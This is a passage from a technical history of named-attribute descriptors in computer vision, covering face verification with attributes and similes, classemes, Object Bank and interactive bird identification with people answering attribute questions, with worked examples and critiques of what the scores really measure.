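Similes scored 0.52 percentage points higher than attributes, a difference of about 31 of the 6,000 pairs. The standard deviation across the ten groups was 1.58 points for attributes and 1.31 for similes. Dividing these by √10 gives standard errors of about 0.50 and 0.41, so the ranges around the two averages overlap. The difference is not statistically significant by the rule that Huang and colleagues give with the benchmark.

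The comparison also gave similes two advantages. There were 2,880 of them and only 65 attributes, and they learned from pictures labelled with people's identities, which is very close to the task itself, whereas the attribute classifiers never received identity labels. The benchmark's curators, Huang and Learned-Miller (2014), later introduced rules in *Labeled Faces in the Wild* that put systems using outside identity labels in a separate category, so attributes and similes no longer compete with each other.

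The experiment shows that a short list of names leaves out useful information, not that names reduce accuracy. Adding similes raised the attribute system's accuracy by 1.67 points, and adding attributes to the simile system raised its accuracy by 1.15 points. The team explained the second gain by noting that two people of different genders could both have eyes like Salma Hayek's and a nose like Meryl Streep's, and the gender classifier would tell them apart.

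A better decision step could also make up for the lack of similes. Song and colleagues used 73 attribute scores published by the Columbia team. A linear SVM on the differences between scores reached 83.4 per cent accuracy. Reducing the influence of attributes with inaccurate classifiers raised this to 84.5 per cent. They then measured which attributes tend to occur in the same people, such as beards and bushy eyebrows, and added a penalty for giving related attributes very different weights. This raised accuracy to 85.5 per cent with named attributes alone.

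Similes were easier to add than attributes. To add a reference person, the team needed only photographs of that person, while each new attribute required a word, a few example pictures and a thousand labels that annotators agreed on.

### The 2011 version

*Describable Visual Attributes for Face Verification and Image Search* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2011) combined the two lines of work in a journal article. The list of attributes had grown from 65 to 73, with additions including heavy makeup, earrings, necklace, necktie and five o'clock shadow. The newer list also replaced "nose size" and "eye width" with "big nose" and "narrow eyes", so a reader can tell what a positive score means.

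The extra attributes and retrained classifiers made little difference to verification. Combined accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild rose from 85.29 to 85.54 per cent, or from 84.52 to 84.78 after the curators' correction, a gain of about 15 correct pairs out of 6,000. The published margin fell from 1.23 to 0.35 points, but the earlier figure was a standard deviation, whereas the benchmark's rules specify a standard error. Dividing the earlier figure by √10 gives a standard error of 0.39, so the results had not necessarily become more consistent.

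### Judgements behind the names

The 2009 list includes "attractive woman", and the 2011 list adds "attractive man". The classifier for "attractive woman" was 81.13 per cent accurate, nearly the same as the 81.22 per cent for "male", but its accuracy only measures how well it predicts the opinions of online workers. Attractiveness is a matter of opinion, whereas a labeller can be wrong about whether someone is wearing eyeglasses. The team also kept only unanimous labels, so the classifier learned only from faces on which the workers agreed.

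Song and colleagues found that people who scored high on "attractive woman" also tended to score high on heavy makeup, lipstick, earrings, necklace and youth. This does not prove that the classifier responds to makeup, since the workers may have preferred young women who wore it. Either way, a user who sees only the word "attractive" would not know how closely the score is correlated with these other attributes.

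Race labels have a similar problem, though they look more factual. FaceTracer's labellers could choose only White, Black or Asian, while the 2009 system had separate classifiers for Asian, Black, Indian and White. Both sets of labels recorded how strangers classified a face in a photograph, not how the person would describe themselves. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that FaceTracer's labels reflected a group consensus rather than one strict definition. People whose appearance did not fit a category neatly were the most likely to be left out of the 2009 training data, because three workers would disagree about them.

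The accuracy of an attribute's name matters much more in search than in verification. In verification, a score can help to match two photographs even if its name is wrong, as long as the score is similar in both. A classifier that calls the same person "Indian" in every picture is useful for this whatever the person's background. In a search, the user chooses the name and relies on its meaning. The FaceTracer team proposed that witnesses to a crime could use the system to narrow a list of suspects. If the race classifier disagreed with the witness about the right person's face, multiplying the probabilities would push that person down the list, and the witness might never see the photograph.

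## Images described by banks of classifier and detector scores, 2010–2013

In face verification, a score could help match two photographs even if it did not measure what its name described. In 2010, two teams used named scores to describe pictures of every kind. Both ran a large bank of classifiers, trained in advance for things such as "swimmer" or "sailboat", and passed the outputs to a simple linear classifier. They disagreed about whether the scores had to match their names. One team treated the names mainly as a way to collect training pictures, while the other believed the method worked because the outputs recorded which objects were in the image.

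### Classemes

*Efficient Object Category Recognition Using Classemes* (Torresani, Szummer and Fitzgibbon, 2010) is about searching large image collections for categories that nobody had anticipated. A user might supply a few pictures of ducks, and the system would have to learn the category and find more examples while the user waited. The most accurate classifiers of the time were too slow for this because their kernels compared every stored image with the training images, which arrived only with the query. Linear classifiers, which only multiply and add, were fast enough but inaccurate on low-level features.

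Their solution was to run the slow classifiers in advance, for a fixed list of categories. Each classifier gives one score, which they called a *classeme*, and the list of scores is the descriptor:

f(x) = [φ₁(x), φ₂(x), …, φ_C(x)]

Here x is the image, C is the number of categories, and φ₁(x) is the score for the first category. To recognise something new, the system trains a linear SVM on these lists of scores. The image affects the answer only through the named scores, so this is a strict bottleneck.

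The names came from LSCOM, the list of concepts for television news. A later account, *Classemes* (Torresani, Szummer and Fitzgibbon, 2014), says the team started with an expanded version of 2,832 concepts. They removed abstract groupings, plurals and near-duplicates, leaving 2,659. They kept nearly everything else because it was hard to predict which categories would be useful.

For each category, the team took the top 150 results from Bing's image search without checking whether they showed that category. They removed only near-copies of pictures in their main test set. For negative examples, they used one random image from each of the other categories. The classifier, LP-β, used 13 sets of low-level features, including colour GIST, edge histograms and a bag of visual words. It trains a separate nonlinear SVM on each set and then learns how to weight the SVMs' outputs.

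The main test was Caltech-256, a collection of pictures in 256 object categories. With 30 training pictures per category, a linear SVM on the 1,500 most reliable classemes labelled 36 per cent of the test pictures correctly. An LP-β classifier trained directly on the 256 categories, with the same low-level features, reached 42 per cent, which the team took as the state of the art. A linear SVM on the low-level features was less than half as accurate as the one on classemes. Classemes therefore kept most of LP-β's accuracy with much less computation. With five training pictures per category, training took about 9 minutes, compared with more than 23 hours for LP-β.

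The 2010 abstract gives the 36 per cent accuracy for a descriptor of 200 bytes per image, but according to the 2014 account, that accuracy required full-precision scores. Keeping only the sign of each of the 1,500 scores reduced the descriptor to 187.5 bytes and lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points.

One-bit scores made very large searches possible. Torresani and colleagues indexed about 10 million images from ImageNet by listing, for each classeme, the images with a positive score. To search for a new category, they trained a classifier from 10 positive examples and forced most of its weights to zero, so that the search could skip most of the lists. Ranking all the images took about 30 seconds, and on average more than 30 per cent of the top ten results were correct, compared with about 0.005 per cent for random ranking.

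Some classemes had the same names as test categories. If the classifier for a test category could rely on the classeme with the same name, the results would be weak evidence of how well classemes work for new categories. The team found 28 such overlaps in Caltech-256, removed them in a separate run, and reported that performance was "essentially unchanged", without giving figures. Matching names are therefore unlikely to explain the results, but closely related classemes may still have helped. For example, removing "lighthouse" from the vocabulary would still leave "bell tower".

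### A duck described by swimmers and bombers

The classemes with the highest weights for "duck" were "body of water", "bomber plane", "swimmer", "walking" and "straight". Torresani and colleagues called it only partly correct to assume that the system recognises a duck because it scores high on "body of water" and various kinds of bird.

They proposed that the "swimmer" classifier responds mainly to water texture. The "bomber plane" classifier may respond to C-shaped curves like an aircraft's nose and V shapes like its wings and tail, which also occur in ducks. After looking at the training pictures, they suggested that "walking" might mean an upside-down V outdoors and "straight" might mean clutter and faces. According to the 2010 abstract, category classifiers often encode "ancillary image characteristics" instead of the category itself, and these can be combined to recognise unrelated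 things.

The descriptions in this example are guesses, because the team did not measure what each classifier responded to. Their other published results also suggest that the names are a poor guide. They trained linear SVMs on one-bit classemes and listed the five classemes with the largest weights, positive or negative, for each Caltech-256 category. Some lists make sense, such as the one for skyscraper, which included "clocktower" and "bell tower", but the list for zebra was "compressed gas tank", "cooking vessel", "slope", "cables" and "food delivery person". The list for duck included "rubble strewn area", "cat" and "hang glider", and shared nothing with the earlier duck list. The two classifiers used the same bank but identified ducks in different ways, so neither list reliably describes a duck.

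Correcting a score that is useful but misnamed can cause a classification error. For example, a duck classifier might double the "body of water" and "bomber plane" scores, add them, and label the image "duck" if the total is above 2.5. A photograph of a duck scores 0.9 for "body of water" and 0.7 for "bomber plane", for a total of 3.2. If a user sees no bomber in the picture and sets that score to zero, the total falls to 1.8 and the classifier no longer recognises the duck. The correction was accurate, but it removed evidence about the duck's shape that the classifier needed. Later work on concept bottleneck models describes a related problem, called concept leakage.

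Torresani and colleagues did not intend anyone to make such corrections. They stated that classemes were not meant to assign semantic labels to images, and they distinguished classemes from attributes partly for this reason.

### Object Bank

The object names mattered more in *Object Bank* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2010), which proposed describing a scene by the objects in it. The paper argued that low-level features often fail to separate scenes that people find very different. For example, a wooded mountain and a city street can produce similar edge statistics although they contain different objects.

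Object Bank uses detectors, which score each position in an image, whereas classemes come from classifiers that give the whole image one score. For most objects, a detector slides a window across the image and measures how well each part matches a learned model of the object's shape. For materials such as sky, water and sand, Object Bank uses a texture classifier. Each detector produces a *response map*, with high values where the object is likely to be.

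The team chose objects whose names were among the 1,000 most frequent in each of several large image collections. They trained each detector on 100 to 200 pictures in which people had drawn a box around the object. These pictures were labelled much more carefully than the unfiltered web search results used for classemes.

The descriptor records where each object seems to be and at what size. Each detector runs at 12 scales. The system divides each response map in three ways, as a single cell, a 2-by-2 grid and a 4-by-4 grid, and keeps the highest response in each of the 21 cells. In a picture of a yacht in the lower left corner, the "sailboat" entries should be high for that corner and low for the upper right.

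One object therefore contributes 12 × 21 = 252 numbers. The 2010 paper describes 200 detectors, which would give 50,400 numbers, but it reports a length of 44,604. That matches the 177 detectors given by Li, Su and colleagues (2013) in a longer article, also called *Object Bank*. By comparison, the main classeme experiments used 1,500 numbers per image.

### Selecting whole objects

With 44,604 inputs and fewer than a hundred training pictures per scene, a classifier can easily fit accidental patterns. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by making the classifier choose a small set of objects. For each type of scene, they trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The training algorithm minimised this quantity:

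(1/m) Σᵢ log(1 / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, β)) + λ Σⱼ ‖βⱼ‖

The first part measures prediction error over m training images, where xᵢ is the descriptor of image i, yᵢ indicates whether the image shows the scene in question, and β contains all the weights. The second part is a penalty on the weights, and the constant λ sets its strength. The group βⱼ contains the 252 weights for object j, and ‖βⱼ‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

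The penalty makes the classifier drop whole objects. Because it uses the length of an object's weight vector and not the squared length, even very small weights add λ to the penalty for each unit of length. If an object's scores do not reduce the prediction error by more than that, the classifier sets all 252 of its weights to zero. A more common penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, also produces zeros, but it treats each weight separately and may keep a few scattered positions for every object. The team also tried combining the two penalties, which removes whole objects and then unhelpful positions and sizes within the remaining ones.

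These methods could discard 75 per cent of the numbers while losing less than 3 per cent in accuracy. The group method then used no more than 45 objects. The remaining weights were often easy to interpret. "Sailboat", "boat" and "sky" had high weights for sailing scenes, and for beaches the classifier gave most weight to "cloud" in the upper half of the picture. However, the objects kept for beaches also included "fork". Selecting whole objects makes the weights easier to read, but it cannot ensure that a detector responds to the object it is named after.

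### Results on scenes

The table compares Li and colleagues' results, from a plain logistic regression, with the best earlier results they cited.

| Test | Categories | Object Bank | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-Scene | 15 kinds of place | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| UIUC-Sports | 8 sports | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| MIT Indoor | 67 kinds of indoor place | 37.6% | 26% |

The largest gain was on indoor places. The team explained that a living room and a bedroom have similar overall textures but contain different objects. The position of objects also mattered indoors. In the 2013 experiments, accuracy on MIT Indoor rose from 36.2 per cent with one cell covering the whole image to 42.6 per cent with the full set of cells. The same change raised accuracy on UIUC-Sports only from 81.1 to 82.0 per cent, presumably because a horse is a sign of polo wherever it appears in the image.

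Object Bank was clearly ahead only briefly. In 2013, Li and colleagues raised its accuracy on MIT Indoor to 47.1 per cent by recording a histogram of the responses in each cell, but convolutional networks soon did much better. Their best version of Object Bank reached 84.54 per cent on UIUC-Sports, where systems that learned unnamed features from low-level measurements had by then reached between 79.37 and 85.7 per cent.

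In *Objects as Attributes for Scene Classification*, Li, Su and colleagues reported that adding GIST or SIFT features to the object scores increased accuracy on outdoor and indoor scenes from the LabelMe collection. Combining GIST with SIFT did not help, so the object scores seemed to supply information that these features lacked. The combined system is no longer a strict bottleneck, because its scene classifier also uses GIST or SIFT features directly.

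In the same experiments, accuracy levelled off after about two dozen detectors. Hauptmann and colleagues had estimated that searching the news would require thousands of concepts, but distinguishing eight or nine kinds of scene is a much easier task. The main Object Bank paper reported that accuracy kept rising as the bank grew, so the team's results conflict on how much the later detectors added.

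### Did the detectors need to detect their objects?

To test whether the detectors' meaning affected accuracy, Li and colleagues built a "pseudo" bank of detectors with the same structure but random numbers in place of the learned weights. The real bank was significantly more accurate, which they attributed largely to training the detectors on images of objects.

This control shows that training helped, but it does not isolate the effect of names, because a random detector has learned nothing about pictures. Like Rasiwasia and colleagues' random groups of photographs, it does not show whether trained but unnamed groups would do as well.

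The random detectors also worked better than one might expect. In 2013, Li and colleagues wrote that the pseudo bank performed "reasonably well". They found that the random detector that best separated pictures with sailboats from other pictures responded everywhere except on the sailboat. Its output helped to identify sailing scenes even though it failed to detect the sailboat itself.

On UIUC-Sports, a classifier using only the 252 numbers from one trained object detector generally labelled 40 to 60 per cent of the pictures correctly, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing among the eight sports. The bank included detectors for microwaves and dishwashers, which are rare at sporting events, so much of this accuracy probably came from shapes and textures that the detectors picked up by accident. Detectors that were better at finding their own objects were not necessarily more useful for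 recognising the scene. Li and colleagues suggested that some of the most accurate detectors were for objects unrelated to these sports.

Other results support the view that objects matter. When people supplied the true object names for each picture, a classifier using only those names identified the scene 90 per cent of the time on LabelMe and 100 per cent on UIUC-Sports. Unlike Farhadi and colleagues' list of attributes, this vocabulary was sufficient, so the system would have been very accurate with perfect detectors.

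But people supplied the true names, so this result concerns the vocabulary and not the detectors' scores. The gap between 100 and 76.3 per cent shows that those scores conveyed much less about the sport than the true names would have.

Li and colleagues found that using a type of detector that was better at finding objects made the whole bank more accurate. They then trained detectors for 25 relevant objects, such as "oar", "mallet" and "horse", on pictures from UIUC-Sports. This small bank classified the sports more accurately than the general bank of 177 objects, using about one seventh as many numbers to describe each image. The new "sailboat" detector found sailboats more accurately than the old one and was more useful for classifying the sports. Both detectors had the same name, so the improvement came from what they had learned to recognise. However, the comparison favours the new bank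 because the team chose and trained its detectors for this collection.

The comparison with classemes is less informative. Object Bank reached 39 per cent on Caltech-256, against 36 per cent for classemes, and Li and colleagues credited its use of position and meaning. But Object Bank also had about 30 times as many numbers per image and cleaner training data, and any of these differences could explain the gap of three percentage points. Object Bank took 5 hours to train, compared with 9 minutes for classemes.

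### Classemes without names

Cusano, Satta and Santini (2012), in *Unsupervised classemes*, came closer to the missing control. They reasoned that if classemes work through shapes and textures that have little to do with their names, the names may be unnecessary or even harmful. For example, a classifier that must separate aircraft from birds has to ignore the rounded nose they share, although this shape might help recognise something else.

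They divided a set of low-level features into 15 parts. For each part, they used a clustering algorithm to sort the training images into 5 or 10 groups, then trained an SVM to recognise each group. This produced 75 or 150 classifier scores, none of which had a name.

To compare descriptors, they clustered the test images without labels and counted an image as correct if it belonged to the most common category in its cluster. They used ten clearly distinct subjects from the Simplicity collection, eight kinds of outdoor scene, and the UIUC-Sports pictures.

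| Descriptor | Simplicity | Outdoor scenes | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIST | 33.7% | 57.1% | 46.2% |
| Object Bank | 57.8% | 70.0% | 43.1% |
| Classemes | 65.0% | 76.4% | 62.0% |
| Classifiers for unnamed groups | 81.7% | 65.0% | 57.0% |

The unnamed scores did best on the easiest collection and beat GIST on all three, so training a bank of classifiers was useful even without names. But classemes did better on scenes and sports. Cusano and colleagues explained that training with labels can make a classifier respond to differences that clustering misses. For example, a classifier for tall buildings must respond to long vertical lines to distinguish tall buildings from ordinary streets.

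These results do not show exactly how much naming the outputs helped, because the descriptors also differed in their low-level features, training pictures and length. The clustering test also put Object Bank at a disadvantage. Object Bank did worse than GIST on the sports pictures, although a classifier trained on Object Bank scores had reached 76.3 per cent on the same collection. Object Bank contains many irrelevant numbers, and without labels the clustering algorithm could not identify them.

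### Actions and events in video

Sadanand and Corso carried the idea over to video in *Action Bank* (2012), where the bank consisted of detectors for actions instead of objects.

*Detection Bank* (Althoff, Song and Darrell, 2012) kept the object detectors but recorded different information about their responses. Object Bank stores the highest response in each cell, even if it is too weak to count as a detection, and does not count objects. Detection Bank discards weak responses and, where several boxes overlap on one object, keeps only the strongest. For each cell, it then records the number of detections, the sum of their scores and whether there were any. Averaging these values over a video's key frames gives quantities that people can understand, such as the average number of people in view. For example, many candles and balloons with no wedding dress would suggest a birthday party.

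The test used 2,025 videos of 15 kinds of event, including weddings, parades and changing a tyre. Object Bank alone classified 58.95 per cent correctly, and Detection Bank, with 208 detectors taken from Object Bank, classified 49.26 per cent correctly. Its counts were easier to understand, but they left out weak responses that had helped the classifier. Li and colleagues had found a similar result for still pictures. On 15-Scene, recording only where each object was detected, with its score, gave 62.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.9 per cent for the full descriptor.

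Adding the counts to Object Bank raised accuracy to 66.79 per cent without any new detectors, so the counts contained information that a linear classifier could not easily get from the raw responses. Adding 29 more detectors raised accuracy to 68.26 per cent. Althoff and colleagues left open whether detecting meaningful categories differed from having a large number of random filter responses.

### Names as content and names as a source of pictures

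The two teams' disagreement involves two separate claims. One is that it helps to train classifiers on groups of pictures people consider similar. The other is that each classifier's score must then correspond to its name.

The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. Trained object detectors beat random ones, and classemes beat classifiers trained on unnamed clusters in two of the three collections. Torresani and colleagues accepted this claim even though they did not care about labels. They pointed out that search engines probably rank pictures using records of which ones people click on, so the top results for a word reflect human judgements of similarity. They could obtain these judgements easily by typing 2,659 names into a search engine.

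The second claim is a much weaker explanation of accuracy. Individual Object Bank detectors helped to identify sports in which their objects were unlikely to appear, and reducing the responses to a list of detected objects made the results worse. More accurate detectors improved the bank, so correct names helped, but a score could be useful without a correct name. A researcher who only wants accuracy can therefore treat names as a temporary aid, or drop them and learn the groups directly. *PICODES* (Bergamo, Torresani and Fitzgibbon, 2011) did the latter and beat classemes at every descriptor length tested.

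The second claim is the one that matters for explanation, correction and search by words, as it was in face search. The random detector that responded to everything except the sailboat was useful for recognising sailing, but a search engine that highlighted the detector's strongest responses would show the user the sea and the sky.

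## Recognition with a person answering attribute questions, 2010–2014

In the systems described so far, classifiers had to detect the named properties, and many did so poorly. In 2010 Steve Branson and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, and the California Institute of Technology, gave part of this work to the user. Their system identified birds through a visual version of twenty questions. It made an initial estimate of the species from the photograph and revised it after each answer the user gave about the bird's colours and shapes. Users could answer these questions without knowing the species.

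### Combining the photograph with the answers

The system needs the probability of each species c, given the photograph x and the user's answers u₁ to u_t. Bayes' rule splits this into two factors:

p(c | x, u₁, …, u_t) ∝ p(c | x) · p(u₁, …, u_t | c, x)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each result by the total over all species makes the probabilities sum to 1. The first factor is the probability of species c that the computer estimates from the photograph alone. The second is the probability that a person looking at this photograph would give these answers if the bird belonged to species c.

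Nobody can estimate the second factor separately for every photograph. Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014), who brought the 2010 system and its successor together in *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*, simplified it with two assumptions: the answers depend on the species and not on the particular photograph, and for a given species the answer to one question does not affect the answer to another. The formula becomes:

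p(c | x, u₁, …, u_t) ∝ p(c | x) · p(u₁ | c) · p(u₂ | c) · … · p(u_t | c)

Each new answer therefore multiplies the probability of every species by one number. Both assumptions can fail. Backlighting can hide a yellow belly from both the classifier and the user, and the formula would count their errors as independent evidence. A female indigo bunting is brown, so a user's answers about several parts of her body will all be unusual for the species at the same time.

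Any classifier that outputs probabilities can supply the first factor. Belongie, a member of the team, notes in his slides *Visipedia Tool Ecosystem for Dataset Curation and Annotation* that the 2010 version used one SVM for each species, trained with 15 pictures per species.

The second factor came from workers on Mechanical Turk, who answered the questions for pictures of known species. The 2014 article estimates the probability of a "yes" for species c as

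p(yes | c) = (4p + k) / (4 + n)

where n is the number of answers for that species, k is the number that were "yes", and p is the share of "yes" answers over all species. The formula adds four imaginary answers with the average opinion. Suppose 30 per cent of all answers to "Is the belly yellow?" are "yes", but none of the six answers for blue jays is. The estimate is then 1.2/10, or 0.12, and not zero. A zero would rule out blue jays for good as soon as one user thought a belly looked yellow.

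### Choosing the next question

A good question should leave the system less uncertain, whatever the answer. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*:

H = −Σ_c p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the current probability of species c. Entropy is zero when one species has probability 1, and it is 2 bits when four species are equally likely. Before asking a question, the system works out what the entropy would be after each possible answer u, and weights the results by how likely each answer is. The *expected information gain* is the average fall:

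gain = H(now) − Σ_u p(u) H(after u)

The system asks the question with the largest gain. To predict an answer, it averages p(u | c) over the species, weighting each by its current probability. A question scores well if it divides the likely species about evenly and people answer it consistently.

An invented example has four species, three yes-or-no questions and a backlit photograph of an American goldfinch. People give the expected answer to each question 90 per cent of the time.

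| Species | Yellow belly? | Cone-shaped beak? | Black wings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yellow warbler | Yes | No | No |
| Indigo bunting | No | Yes | No |
| Blue jay | No | No | No |

From the photograph, the classifier gives the goldfinch a probability of 0.40, the bunting 0.30, the jay 0.20 and the warbler 0.10. The entropy is 1.85 bits. A "yes" to the belly question would reduce it to 1.22 bits and a "no" to 1.42. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected gain is 1.85 − 1.32 = 0.53 bits. The expected gain is 0.51 bits for the wing question and 0.46 for the beak question, so the system asks about the belly.

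The user sees a dark belly and wrongly answers "no". That answer multiplies the probabilities of the goldfinch and the warbler by 0.1 and those of the bunting and the jay by 0.9. The wings question would now give only 0.17 bits of information, because the one bird with black wings has become unlikely. The system asks about the beak, then the wings, and the user answers both correctly.

| Species | Photograph alone | After "belly not yellow" (wrong) | After "cone-shaped beak" | After "black wings" |
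|---|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.12 | **0.55** |
| Yellow warbler | 0.10 | 0.02 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Indigo bunting | 0.30 | **0.54** | **0.82** | 0.41 |
| Blue jay | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The goldfinch ranks first despite the mistake. It and the bunting each contradict one of the three answers, so the answers alone would have left them tied, and the photograph broke the tie. A field guide that required every answer to match would have eliminated all four species.

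This problem is common with real users. In a test without computer vision, Branson and colleagues found that users who always gave the official answer could identify any of 200 species within 8 yes-or-no questions, close to the theoretical minimum. When they fed real workers' answers into the same strict procedure, accuracy levelled off at about 20 per cent. One person might call a bird brown and another call it buff, and a single answer that differed from the official one eliminated the right species. With the learned answer probabilities, accuracy kept rising as users answered more questions, although they needed many more than 8.

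### The 2010 results

The team tested the first version on Birds-200, a collection of 6,033 photographs of 200 species. The 25 questions covered 288 yes-or-no attributes from a birdwatching website, and workers marked each answer as a guess, probable or definite. In the tests, the team replayed these stored answers instead of asking live users.

Hays reports in his lecture slides *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing* that computer vision alone identified 19 per cent of the birds, the answers alone 66 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent, so computer vision added little to final accuracy. In a second test, the simulated user stopped as soon as the system's top guess was right. Computer vision then reduced the average number of questions from 11.11 to 6.43, or by over 40 per cent, with most of the saving on easy pictures.

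Hays asks whether reducing the number of questions from 11 to 6 is that significant. He also points out that the second test assumes users can always tell when the system has reached the right species, which is doubtful for people who could not name the bird themselves. The photographs were also easier than a user's own would be, because the team had cropped them around the bird.

On Animals with Attributes, a collection of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes, computer vision reduced the average number of questions from 5.94 to 4.11. The team drew each simulated answer at random from the collection's record of how people describe that animal, so the simulated users made errors at exactly the rates the system expected, which real users would not.

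### Answers as separate evidence

The system uses attributes throughout, but it is not a strict bottleneck. In its main version, the classifier predicts the species directly from low-level features, and the formula multiplies this prediction, p(c | x), by separate factors for the user's answers. The photograph therefore still influences the result after the user has answered every question.

The system can estimate whether a bird's belly is yellow, but only from the probable species and the answers people usually give for that species. The classifier does not detect attributes itself, so a user has none to correct. If it classifies a goldfinch as a bunting with near certainty, the system will predict the answer "not yellow" whatever the pixels around the belly look like.

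The version without computer vision has the bottleneck form y = f(g(x)), with the person acting as g. It reached 66 per cent accuracy using named properties that people detected. It could not separate the other third of the birds because either people's answers were too inconsistent or the list of questions was too short.

### Clicking on the beak

The 2010 classifier computed its features over the whole picture, but similar birds often differ only in a small area such as the throat. A better classifier would have to find the bird's parts first. *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) described one that did this with the user's help. The system could ask any of 312 yes-or-no questions or request one of 13 clicks, such as "Click on the beak".

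A click helps identify the species indirectly, by improving the system's estimates of where the parts are. The system keeps a probability for every possible position of each part and treats a click as likely to be near the part's true position. It also models how parts lie relative to one another, so a click on the beak changes the estimates for the head and breast too. It then measures the attributes again at the new positions.

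Clicks were also quick, at about 3.0 seconds each compared with 7.6 for an attribute question. Wah and colleagues therefore changed the selection rule to divide the expected gain by the expected time:

next question = the one with the largest gain / expected seconds

They tested the system on a new collection, CUB-200-2011, which has 11,788 uncropped photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph is labelled with 15 part positions and 312 attributes. Koh and colleagues later used the same collection for concept bottleneck models.

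In this version, the classifier did use attributes. A field guide supplied a fixed list of attributes for each species, and the system multiplied the probabilities that its detectors gave to those attributes. Without a user, it identified only 10.3 per cent of the birds, or 17.3 per cent when the team supplied the true positions of the parts.

The systems still combined the user's answers with the detectors' scores instead of replacing the scores. Suppose two species differ only in belly colour, and the detector gives "yellow" a probability of 0.01. The user answers "yellow", and users are right 90 per cent of the time. The detector's odds are 99 to 1 against yellow, and the answer multiplies the odds for yellow by 9, which leaves them at 11 to 1 against. An intervention on a concept bottleneck model would replace the detector's score with the user's answer. Multiplying is the better rule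 when users are often wrong and the detector is well calibrated, but it means a detector that is confidently wrong can outweigh a user who is right.

### The 2014 system

The 2014 article added 29 multiple-choice questions, 12 that allow one answer and 17 that allow more than one. "What colour is the wing?" can replace 15 yes-or-no questions. When the system used these together with the 312 yes-or-no questions and 15 part clicks, the average time per bird fell from 58.4 seconds to 20.53. The table gives the times for both systems with different components removed.

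| Version | 2011 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 58.4 s | 20.5 s |
| Questions chosen by gain, ignoring time | 94.0 s | 32.5 s |
| Questions chosen at random | 165.8 s | 42.3 s |
| No part clicks | 78.8 s | 23.1 s |
| No computer vision | 110.9 s | 76.7 s |

Clicks from the user saved 20 seconds in 2011 but less than 3 seconds in 2014, when the classifier was much better at finding the bird by itself. The 2014 system asked for a click as its first question about half the time, and rarely after that. Random questions did much better in 2014 than in 2011, partly because the 2014 ones excluded yes-or-no questions.

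The article's introduction puts the improvement in automatic accuracy at 10.3 to 56.8 per cent, while its results give 56.5 for the best version. Most of this gain came from better features and a better way of finding parts. But the team also compared four ways of getting from the same features to a species:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Through attributes, each detector trained separately | 28.7% |
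| Through attributes, all detectors trained together to identify species | 43.4% |
| Directly to the species | 53.4% |
| Attributes and direct prediction combined | 56.5% |

The strict bottleneck with separately trained detectors was little more than half as accurate as direct prediction. Branson and colleagues suggest this is because a list of attributes is too simple to distinguish the species. Poor detectors also seem to have contributed, since accuracy rose by 14.7 points in the second row, where the list was the same and only the detectors' training changed.

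The joint training behind that recovery may have made the detectors worse at recognising their attributes. The "yellow belly" detector is now trained only to help identify the species, not to match labels for yellow bellies, so it can pick up any other feature that yellow-bellied birds share, which would be a form of concept leakage. The team did not report how well the retrained detectors recognised their attributes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from such leakage.

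Attributes still added 3.1 points when combined with direct prediction, a gain the article credits to sharing detectors between species. The main interactive system nevertheless used direct prediction.

### Twenty-seven people and ten birds each

The 20.53-second figure came from replayed answers. It excludes the time a user spends checking whether the suggested species is right, and was calculated as if that check never fails. The team also ran a live study in which 27 people each identified 10 birds on a website. They could answer questions, or open the pictures of any suggested species and accept it.

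Twenty of the participants had never used the system and knew little about birds. They took 73.7 seconds per bird and were right 54 per cent of the time. Three expert birdwatchers, two of them among the best in the world, took 31.9 seconds and were right 93 per cent of the time. The difference came mostly from the final check, where novices often accepted the wrong sparrow when the system suggested it, because the sparrows all looked alike.

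The instructions may have lowered the novices' accuracy by making 45 extra seconds as bad as choosing the wrong species in the right genus. Practice helped with speed, as people who had tried three birds beforehand averaged 52.7 seconds and those who had tried one averaged 99.6. Five users also tried an ordinary online field guide, which took them 219 seconds per bird and led to worse mistakes.

The classifier used in this study was only 30 per cent accurate. By the time the article appeared, a better classifier could identify about 55 per cent of birds without a user, roughly what novices had achieved with the weaker one. The team did not repeat the study with the better classifier, so nobody knows how much novices would have added. An iPad app based on the work typically needed five or six questions, according to UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Develop an Interactive Field Guide App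 for Birders*.

### From attributes to similarity

Birds were a convenient subject because birdwatchers had already written a vocabulary for describing them. In *Similarity Comparisons for Interactive Fine-Grained Categorization*, Wah, Van Horn and colleagues (2014) argued that this advantage would not carry over to other subjects. Each needs its own list of attributes, usually from an expert, and its own labelling tools. For chairs or paintings, an adequate list may be hard to write. Users may not understand the experts' terms, and a fixed list may lack the attribute that separates two similar classes.

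In their alternative, the user looks at nine pictures and chooses the one most like the bird to be identified. Beforehand, the team showed workers a reference bird and a grid of nine others, and asked them to mark those clearly of a different species. Each response gave several comparisons of the form "A is more like B than like C". From about 93,000 such comparisons, an algorithm placed the 200 species as points in a ten-dimensional space, so that species people found similar lay close together.

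As before, computer vision gives each species a starting probability, and the system multiplies it by the chance that someone looking at that species would choose the picture the user chose. The system selects nine pictures with about equal predicted chances of being chosen, which makes the answer as informative as possible.

With simulated users who never made mistakes and no computer vision, the new system needed an average of 4.32 questions, compared with 6.67 using the 2010 attribute questions. Adding computer vision reduced the average to 2.72. With simulated users who made mistakes, the new system needed 11.53 questions, compared with 14.16 for the 2011 system.

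These counts favour similarity questions. Choosing among nine pictures can supply up to 3.2 bits of information, while a yes-or-no answer can supply at most 1. The choice probably also takes longer, but the team did not count time. The simulated users also judged similarity by the system's own map of the species, with or without random errors, whereas real people may disagree with the map itself.

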